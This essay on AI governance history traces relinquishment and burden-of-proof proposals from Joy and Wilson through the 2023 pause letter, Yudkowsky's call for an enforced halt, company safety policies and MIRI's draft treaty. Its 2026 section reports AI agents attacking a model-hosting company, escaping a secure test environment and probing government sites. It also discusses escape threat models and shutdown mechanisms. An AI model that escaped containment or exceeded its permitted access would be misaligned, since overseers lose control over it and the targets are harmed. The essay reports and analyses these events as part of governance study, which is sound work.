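# Early relinquishment and burden-of-proof proposals and the later debate over pausing and licensing AI

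## What Joy and Wilson proposed, and how AI writers cited them after 2015

Relinquishment means deliberately not developing a technology, or not pursuing the knowledge behind it, because the danger looks too great. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired* magazine that asked humanity to give up the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. In 2013 Grant Wilson, a lawyer associated with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, proposed a treaty covering nearly the same list: bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. He wanted international experts to be able to stop a worrying line of work until the people behind it had addressed the concern, but he did not ask for a general halt.

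Wilson's plan relies on two legal ideas, the precautionary principle and the burden of proof. The precautionary principle permits or requires protective measures before the science is certain when the hazard is serious enough. The burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a technology that nobody has finished building is nearly always inconclusive, so the side that bears the burden will usually lose.

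Calls to pause AI, and calls for developers to prove safety first, closely resemble Joy's and Wilson's proposals. A later work can connect to theirs through direct citation, where it names them; shared precedent, where it relies on the same historical case, such as the ban on chemical weapons; or similar argument without citation, where the reasoning matches but no known reference links the two. Only direct citation is good evidence that a later writer had read the earlier work, since people can easily pick the same precedent or reach the same conclusion independently.

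### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy had spent his career working on operating systems and processors and had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. In 1998 he talked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots, and the conversation unsettled him. He came to think that computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence might arrive by about 2030.

Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that a microbe, molecular machine or robot that can reproduce may multiply past anyone's control, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons also needed rare materials and closely held information, but Joy expected the new technologies to need little beyond knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, while mostly companies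 were developing the new technologies, which had enormous commercial promise. These companies worked under competitive pressure and made a series of small advances that each looked sensible, so no single step was an obvious place to stop.

Joy did not think defences could keep up. He considered the Reagan administration's missile shield and a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for a kind of immune system that would protect the biosphere from runaway replicators. He doubted the missile shield could work, and feared that Drexler's system might attack the biosphere itself. He reached a similar conclusion about genetic engineering and robotics, arguing that shields would not be ready in time and that building them would be about as dangerous as the threat itself. This is the least developed part of the essay. It covers two whole fields in a few lines, and its conclusion looks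 too strong for biology, where Wilson later treated a proven vaccine as a good reason to lift a restriction on a dangerous virus.

With shields ruled out, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice left. He described it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." He did not say which kinds, but wrote that if humanity could agree on where it wanted to go, it might then understand what to give up. Readers can therefore take the essay as a demand to abandon entire fields or as something much narrower.

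Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment is possible. The United States had abandoned their development unilaterally and without preconditions. By Joy's account, it reasoned that such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that pioneers them is arming its future enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then put the renunciation into law. The same reasoning applies to any technology with those traits, but giving up biological weapons meant forgoing little profit, unlike giving up a commercially valuable technology.

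Joy thought the hard part of relinquishment would be verifying it. He argued that compliance is harder to check when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work, and that the new technologies do not divide cleanly into military and commercial uses. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. He also called for new protection for trade secrets and an ethical code that would oblige scientists to blow the whistle. He expected strong resistance over privacy.

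Joy also took comfort from the work already done on verifying the biological weapons treaty, his best example of relinquishment. But Rhodes and Kemp (2024) recount in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* that negotiations for a verification regime failed in the early 2000s and that the treaty still has none. They counted three staff in its support unit, compared with around 500 at the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty and carries out inspections.

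### Wilson's treaty

Thirteen years later, Wilson took the same worry to international law in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, the fullest legal version of the idea. Of the three technologies he covered, he considered only bioengineering an immediate catastrophic risk, pointing to the bird flu virus that scientists had engineered in 2011 to spread among ferrets. He wrote that AI was "currently nowhere near" that level, but he included it in his proposed treaty because he expected it to become dangerous and thought the three fields would merge.

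Much of the proposal turns on what sort of precaution a treaty should demand. Wilson sorted existing treaties by how they use the principle.

In the negative version, used in the UN climate convention of 1992, countries should not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing action. But the clause is worded with "should" and does not require anyone to act.

The exception version permits countries to take precautions. For example, when the scientific evidence on a risk is insufficient, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a member restrict trade in ways the organization's other rules forbid. Each country then picks its own level of protection. Wilson thought this useless against a global catastrophe, because one can start in the country with the weakest protections and reach all the others.

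The affirmative version imposes a duty. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, parties "shall" act in the best interest of conserving the species when there is uncertainty. Specific procedures support this duty. For example, a species on the strictest list must spend a monitored period on a less strict one before it can lose protection. Wilson wanted this version, and he wanted it to bind every state.

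Wilson recognised that governments would not regulate every speculative fear, so he proposed that a body of experts first decide whether the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. He borrowed this test from a European Commission paper of 2000. His example is swarms of nanobots that search for oil underground, which researchers were then studying. The experts would not have to show that the nanobots would escape or do harm, only that the risks were uncertain and that the data gave reasonable grounds for concern. That finding could oblige all member states to regulate the nanobots, or to prohibit them until further research was done. The treaty could then require the nanobots' proponents to rebut the concern to continue developing or using them. If their studies were ambiguous, the restriction would stay.

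Under Wilson's proposal, the experts first bear the burden of proof, at a low threshold, and it then shifts to the developers. This is milder than licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it, although Wilson's experts could also require permits for particular technologies. Wilson never said how much evidence a successful rebuttal takes. This is a large gap, because a treaty that required developers to show that a concern is probably unfounded would be very different from one that required them to show that it is almost certainly unfounded.

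Wilson also proposed a rule for risks whose probability research could never establish. Experts would determine how to prevent the worst case, and states would have to take those measures if the cost was modest. His AI example is a mandatory failsafe in any superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) that controls weapons. Alternatively, states could ban or restrict the technology until evidence showed that the danger could be reduced below the catastrophic level, as with deadly synthetic viruses that have no proven vaccine yet.

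Wilson also proposed shifting the burden of proof in court. He had studied the attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a few scientists feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Courts in the United States and Europe rejected the challenges. The American appeals court held that the plaintiff had shown at most "potential adverse consequences", while the law required a credible threat of harm. Wilson objected that claims about improbable catastrophes can almost never pass such a test, and that judges had dismissed the cases before anyone examined the science properly. He proposed special science courts, national or international, in which the proponent of certain technologies would have to show that they posed no unacceptable risk in order to win. The collider is also evidence against his proposal, because it ran without disaster, as Wilson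 acknowledged, and his rule might have forced its builders to spend years trying to prove it was safe.

Wilson insisted that every state must join the treaty. When the United States considered banning human cloning, a physicist who wanted to try it threatened to move to Mexico or Japan, and Wilson expected AI and nanotechnology developers to have the same option. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and his colleague Seth Baum (2013) surveyed the institutions that might produce such a treaty. They found that AI fell outside the mandates of the World Health Organization and apparently of the UN's environment programme, and that only a member country or certain UN bodies could put the matter before the General Assembly. They leaned towards creating a new body. They also conceded that governments suffered from "treaty fatigue", and that the political will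 might have to come from relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe.

Wilson did cite Joy, but on the narrower matter of publishing genome data. Joy and Kurzweil had together criticised the US government for releasing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and called for an international agreement on publishing such data. Wilson based one of his treaty's provisions on that call.

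### The survey that brought both into AI safety

Both proposals reached AI safety researchers through a literature review by Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They set out to catalogue every kind of response to the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. Their review appeared online in December 2014 and again as a book chapter in 2017.

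Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, called Wilson's "possibly the most detailed AGI regulation proposal so far". They summarize the treaty, the experts, the states' duty to regulate or temporarily prohibit research, and several of the safeguards. They make a minor error in misquoting the trigger as a "reasonable level of concern". A much more important problem is that they leave out the duty to rebut, so they don't explain who must produce what evidence before work can resume. Anyone who knew Wilson only through the survey would have learned about an expert panel with the power to halt research, but not about the burden of proof.

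Joy fared worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy called his essay much discussed and fairly reported his suggestion that it might be necessary to relinquish "at least some aspects" of AGI research, then set out the replies to it.

The sociologist James Hughes, who favoured regulating AGI through state agencies and global cooperation, argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. He also rejected the biological weapons precedent, arguing that no country had given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, nor should it have, and that AGI would have no clear line between safe and dangerous work.

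Relocation counts against a national ban, but a treaty that binds everyone is supposed to prevent it, and Wilson used relocation as an argument for having one. The remaining question is whether every important country would sign. The lack of a clear line is a more serious objection, because getting more countries to sign would not fix it. Joy had partly conceded this problem when he wrote that his technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses.

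Kurzweil's answer was fine-grained relinquishment, which meant banning particular dangerous aspects of a technology and letting general work proceed. He paired this with research into defences, where Joy had seen little hope. The compromise is attractive, but it requires someone to separate the dangerous aspects from the rest, and Hughes said AGI lacks such a line. Kurzweil himself doubted that these measures would suffice for AGI. He thought it might be infeasible, at that time, to find strategies that guaranteed safety, and put his hope in fostering good values in the society that would build the machines.

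Sotala and Yampolskiy sided with the critics and concluded that relinquishment proposals were not viable. They knew of no general, multi-use technology like AGI that anyone had "successfully relinquished for good", and saw no theoretical reason to expect a first case. They were more favorable towards regulation. They granted that it faced great difficulties, but noted that many technologies had come under international rules, and they regarded an AGI arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes.

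A precedent argument against abandonment "for good" does not settle whether countries could hold off for five years, or until some condition is met. The survey mentioned bans that would last only until solutions arrived, and proposals to restrict computer hardware, but it gave one verdict on the whole class of proposals.

### A thin record after the survey

Later direct citations are few. People interested in a pause have mentioned Joy in online discussions as an early example of someone who asked for one. The most substantial later treatment is by an opponent, the American writer James Pethokoukis. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* (April 2024), he used Joy's essay to mark the moment when American optimism about technology gave way to fear. He noted that the essay resurfaces from time to time, most recently in a social media post by Garry Tan, the head of the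 start-up investor Y Combinator.

Pethokoukis argued that Joy's forecasts had failed, since self-replicating nanomachines remained science fiction, gene editing looked more promising than scary, and AI had only recently become worth a serious debate. He also claimed that the essay may have worked. The US government's nanotechnology programme, which began in 2000, never pursued Drexler's molecular machines, "possibly" because of dangers like those Joy described. If so, Joy's essay would have brought about a real case of relinquishment. But Pethokoukis offered no evidence beyond the timing, and the simpler explanation is that the machines were too hard to build. His view of AI also quickly became outdated, because AI, unlike the other items on Joy's list, has since moved towards the forecast.

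We found no later discussion of Wilson's treaty comparable to the survey's. This may be partly because the field is small. Rhodes and Kemp, whose chapter began as a 2019 report, found only a handful of studies on whether international law was fit for catastrophic risks, and no treaty that directly governed human-level AI.

Shared precedents are easier to find. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced by limiting compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. The draft incorporates principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another AI treaty proposal from 2023. Joy had also used the Chemical Weapons Convention, but this is weak evidence that the draft drew on his work, because anyone who wants to ban a dangerous technology will look at the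 few such bans that exist.

Similar arguments are even more common. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Grace (2022) proposed preventing dangerous machines instead of racing to build safer ones first, and presented this as a "basic and obvious thing" to consider. This is Joy's choice between shields and relinquishment, applied only to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt that might last years, decades or centuries. Narrow AI for biology and medicine could continue during the halt, and more activities would be permitted as understanding improved. The scope of this halt is closer to Kurzweil's proposal than to a ban on the whole field.

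The closest parallel to Wilson's proposal is *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI's existential risk. Wilson had thought a new treaty necessary. They derive the duty by combining the human right to life with the precautionary principle, which they argue is already a general principle of international law. They use the wording of the principle that Wilson considered too weak, that a lack of full certainty should not delay preventive measures. They could have reached their position without borrowing from Wilson, though they cite a chapter on AI risk by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that he had also cited.

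The burden of proof entered AI policy through other legal scholars. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed "unlawfulness by default", under which developers would have to show that their technology is not harmful before deploying it. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that this would destroy learning by trial and error, along with the products and growth that such learning brings. Wilson had explicitly rejected trial and error, arguing that society cannot bear the error when the harm is global. Neither position can be right for every use of AI, and Thierer allowed that precaution might suit particular ones, such as pervasive police use of facial recognition. He made no such allowance for bans and pauses. Writing three months after the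 open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months, he called such pauses futile because many nations would never forgo capabilities that their adversaries were building.

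## The 2023 pause letter and the pauses that followed

The main model for the pauses that Thierer dismissed was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 the same month. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, and by early May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

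### A halt and a standard of proof

The signatories wanted evidence of safety as well as a halt. They called on laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and they wanted more confidence for systems with greater potential effects.

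It is unclear how the two demands fit together. On one reading, a laboratory could resume training after six months even if the protocols were unfinished. On another, "at least" six months means until the proof exists, which might take decades. Only the stricter reading puts the burden of proof on developers, as Wilson's duty to rebut would have done. It also specifies how much evidence they need, which Wilson did not. But the standard is the one courts use for criminal convictions, and the signatories wrote that not even these systems' creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. As long as that was true, no developer could have met the standard.

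The institute defended the standard in a note, which claimed that "ample legal precedent exists". Its example was the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which call for systems to pose no "unreasonable safety risk". This is a poor match for the standard, because a new drug can leave plenty of room for doubt and still pose no unreasonable risk. The OECD's principles are also non-binding recommendations.

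Another note lists technologies that society has already paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities such as spreading more easily. The list omits Joy's weapons treaties. Wilson had discussed gain-of-function research and human cloning, but he used cloning as a warning about national bans. All four examples come from biology, and they have the same weakness as Joy's examples because none had anything like AI's commercial value.

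The letter does not mention Joy, Wilson or the precautionary principle. The institute cited twelve works on the risks of AI, none older than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. At least one signatory, Roman Yampolskiy, knew both earlier proposals from his survey with Sotala, but one name among thousands is not evidence that the drafters drew on either. The letter's argument is similar to both proposals but closest to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, since the signatories wanted to stop only the race to ever-larger models and let other AI research continue.

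### Why experts signed

Many of the experts who signed the letter did not expect a pause. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails drew 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms.

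Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month halt, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the names attached could make an impression on the public. They all thought AI was moving too fast and hoped to make regulators and the public pay attention. Some also wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down.

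A few held views much closer to the earlier proposals. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory, said engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right". Wilson had rejected trial and error on the same grounds. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop. Three others, with varying confidence, suggested regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

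About a quarter of those contacted replied, and MIT is heavily overrepresented. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged the small sample and the selection bias. They also let the interviewees approve how the paper represented them, which may have softened some opinions. The study is therefore a poor guide to what share of the signatories held any given view, but it is good evidence that signing did not imply support for the pause itself. Citing the letter's long list of names as expert backing for a halt overstates the case.

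### Objections to the letter

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, raised the problem of competition within days. An interviewer asked him why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023). Pichai asked in reply what that would mean if others carried on, and said he saw no effective way to pause "without getting governments involved".

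The signatories had addressed this objection in the letter by asking for a pause that covered every key actor, with a government moratorium as the fallback. In the interviews, however, they conceded much of the point. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was improbable, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The neuroscientist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave cautious companies "some cover" and believed they had slowed down, but he said nobody could know. Pichai's objection is strong against a voluntary pause but much weaker against a compulsory one.

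Six months is also an arbitrary length, and the institute gave no reason for choosing it. One anonymous signatory struggled to think of a time in history when a six-month delay would not have improved how society adopted a technology. That is an argument for delay in general, and it would apply equally to three months or three years. Other signatories agreed that six months was the wrong request. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

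A pause could even make the next advance more abrupt. If it covered only training, companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods, then train a far larger model on the day it ended. The signatories partly addressed this problem by asking authorities to track large pools of compute and by endorsing OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast the compute used to create new models grows. Such a limit would prevent the jump by stopping companies from using their whole stockpile at once. But it would have to outlast the pause, and the signatories proposed no figure for it.

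Other critics thought that talk of runaway machines drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Many signatories had the same priorities. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with present dangers. He expected phishing emails to become better and more frequent. Rosman feared that criminals would clone voices for fake kidnappings. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the pay and treatment of the content moderators whose work supports these systems. Their worries were reasonable, but a halt on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have done nothing about the models already in use. The letter's other requests, such as liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic content, fit these concerns much better.

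### From a fixed term to a condition

No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In July 2023 several leading companies promised safety measures, including testing their models for dangerous abilities. Later that year the UK government published a guide to safety processes for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The guide advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to protective measures for each threshold, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those measures were not in place.

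Several companies wrote similar policies. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed among their shared elements a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a threshold the company calls Critical, regardless of any plans for release.

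These policies resemble Wilson's scheme, but he gave the first judgement to international experts. Under the policies, a company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules".

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a one-sentence statement. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence,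 at least until it was proved safe and controllable.

The 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. If scientists still disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, the prohibition stays, whereas under a six-month pause training starts again when the time is up. The statement is also stricter than Wilson's treaty because it doesn't require experts to find reasonable grounds for concern first. And it requires public support, which a developer could fail to win even with an excellent safety argument.

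The 2025 statement is narrower in one respect than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped the next generation of commercial models. The statement applies only to systems far beyond human ability. That makes it easier to support but harder to apply, because a company can always describe its next model as something short of superintelligence. Hughes had made a similar objection to relinquishing AGI. The statement also does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists. Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, pointed out that it had no details on how to carry out a moratorium, and that doing so would be difficult. The writer Scott Alexander replied that agreement on a goal can motivate people to work out the details, which is a reasonable defence of a petition but does not answer Ball's objection.

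### Voluntary pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued, much as Pichai had in 2023, that one developer's halt would do little for safety if its competitors carried on. Critics saw this as a broken promise. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the February decision. Anthropic's argument fairly describes the competition it faces, but the earlier commitment was a weak safeguard because the company could withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

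OpenAI took the opposite course, but only after an accident. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red line, the point at which it had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. No law required it to halt.

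In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. One reason was that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

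Anthropic did not follow. A few days earlier it had argued that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies seemed to have swapped roles, and that both were preparing to go public. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) recounted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories at a September staff meeting.

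Before any such agreement existed, OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. The second pause, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again.

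The wording is close to that of the 2023 letter, but the letter's signatories wanted outside experts to audit the protocols, whereas OpenAI judged its own readiness. It had also done so in August, and its agents escaped again within weeks. This is the best evidence so far against letting a developer decide when its own pause should end. The two pauses show that a large laboratory can stop its most advanced training, which Pichai had found hard to picture, and survive the delay. But each lasted two weeks or less, and OpenAI acted after its systems had already misbehaved. Wilson and Baum had feared that governments would not act until a catastrophe occurred, and OpenAI's record suggests that companies may also wait for at least a serious incident.

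Governments have shown little interest in making such pauses compulsory. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, and in September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed something closer to the 2025 statement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. A developer would therefore have to provide evidence before going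 further, but Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they did not ask for a prohibition in the meantime. They did not specify where the first limit would fall or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

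## Yudkowsky's Time op-ed and the case for an enforced global halt

Altman and Brockman wanted to keep building smarter AI under agreed limits, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs. He did so in a TIME op-ed on 29 March 2023, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had spent twenty years warning about machines smarter than people.

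Yudkowsky's central premise is that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. Developers do not know how to make a system care about human life, and a system that did not care would use the atoms in people's bodies for something else, even if it did not hate them. Developers also cannot interpret the huge arrays of numbers that training produces, so he thinks a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. If that went wrong, nobody would be left to learn from the failure and try again.

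Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He called the pause letter better than doing nothing, but he knew of no plan that could be completed with six more months. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the safety research, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

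The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody knows how to make this safe" to near-certain extinction. Not knowing what goals a system will have is compatible with many estimates of the danger, and Yudkowsky gave little reason for choosing the highest. But a much lower estimate can also justify a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

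Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. Governments would track every GPU sold, and neither they nor their militaries would be exempt from the rules. He considered an exception for systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters. If the United States acted first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

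### The passage on force

Yudkowsky wrote that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a cluster. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one critic objected that a prominent member of the community was calling for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The critic saw this as a reason to reject naive utilitarianism, which lets a good enough goal justify extreme acts. Others accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, or nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join the halt.

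He answered in notes dated 30 and 31 March, which a later repost of the TIME piece includes. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and said he had been open about the force his proposal would involve so that opponents could argue it was too much. He distinguished lawful force from unlawful violence. He also denied proposing the first use of nuclear weapons, saying that the strikes would be conventional and the risk was that the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thought governments should announce such threats well in advance, because unclear ones had helped start both world wars.

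This answers the charge that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes. But a strike is hard to call "lawful" when the target country never signed the treaty, and he conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories. His precedent was Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and he meant his rule to cover Russia too. The threat would be credible only if the governments making it believed that a data centre could kill their own populations. The most dangerous case is a nuclear power that does not believe this, because a strike there could start a war over a disputed forecast. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the policy, but presented it as what survival would require.

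### From forbidden knowledge to scarce hardware

The op-ed mentions neither Joy nor Wilson. Yudkowsky may well have known about both proposals, since a researcher at his institute had co-written the survey that covered them, but his plan differs a good deal from Joy's.

Joy wanted to give up certain kinds of knowledge in three fields but did not specify which kinds, whereas Yudkowsky named one activity to stop, training above a cap. Joy set no end date and thought some knowledge was best forgone. Yudkowsky's halt was also indefinite, but it was meant to allow time to solve a problem he considered solvable in principle. Joy relied on treaties and scientists' consciences, and never proposed military force. He even repeated the historian Richard Rhodes's suggestion that insisting on sanctions had helped doom the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear technology.

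The most important difference between Joy's and Yudkowsky's proposals is how inspectors would check compliance. Joy thought inspections would have to cover cyberspace as well as laboratories, because the technologies that worried him required little beyond knowledge. Yudkowsky would have inspectors count chips, which are scarce and which the most capable AI has turned out to need. This makes relinquishing such AI easier to police than Joy feared.

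Others had proposed hardware limits years earlier, and Sotala and Yampolskiy classed them as a form of relinquishment. Anthony Berglas, who expected computers to match the human brain very soon, wanted to outlaw more powerful processors, make new ones weaker and destroy existing ones. He later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They did not record his reasons.

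The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in chips depended on a few expensive, centralised factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. His observation has held up well. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML produces.

### MIRI's halt and draft treaty

MIRI has since turned Yudkowsky's demand into a programme. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its researchers proposed that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide on demand. A government could support building it without agreeing that it was time to stop. A halt would begin by dealing with any emergency, such as an AI that had escaped its developers, followed by a pause of months or years and then a long moratorium. The moratorium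 would end when there was "justified confidence" that further development would not cause a catastrophe. The researchers admitted that the field lacked even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that point.

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty, to show what the prohibition in that October's statement on superintelligence could look like in practice. It measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs:

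| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval; inspectors monitor it and can stop it |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Using models that already exist | Allowed |
| Holding more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in a monitored facility |

The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is very strict. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and by 2025 about thirty models had used more than ten times that much computing power. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI set the limit well below the frontier "as a precautionary measure", because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need and developers learn what a model can do only after training it. This numerical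 limit applies the precautionary principle more strictly than Wilson's version, because a developer could not exceed it by showing that its general-purpose model was safe. The treaty's technical body could, however, authorise specialised runs, for example in medicine.

Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips cost about $500,000 and would need two years to reach the main limit. The technical body would track chips from the factory onwards, and member states could demand inspections at short notice, a procedure the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft also protects whistleblowers, as Joy had wanted. States could use sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on their facilities. They would have to limit collateral harm and stop once the forbidden work stopped. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China,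 would review whether the force was necessary and proportionate. The draft therefore still allows the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed, but adds rules and a review process.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for resuming. Researchers would need years of success in solving problems of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would have to agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. These conditions are sensible but vague, and the people who wanted to resume would have to persuade governments that they had been met.

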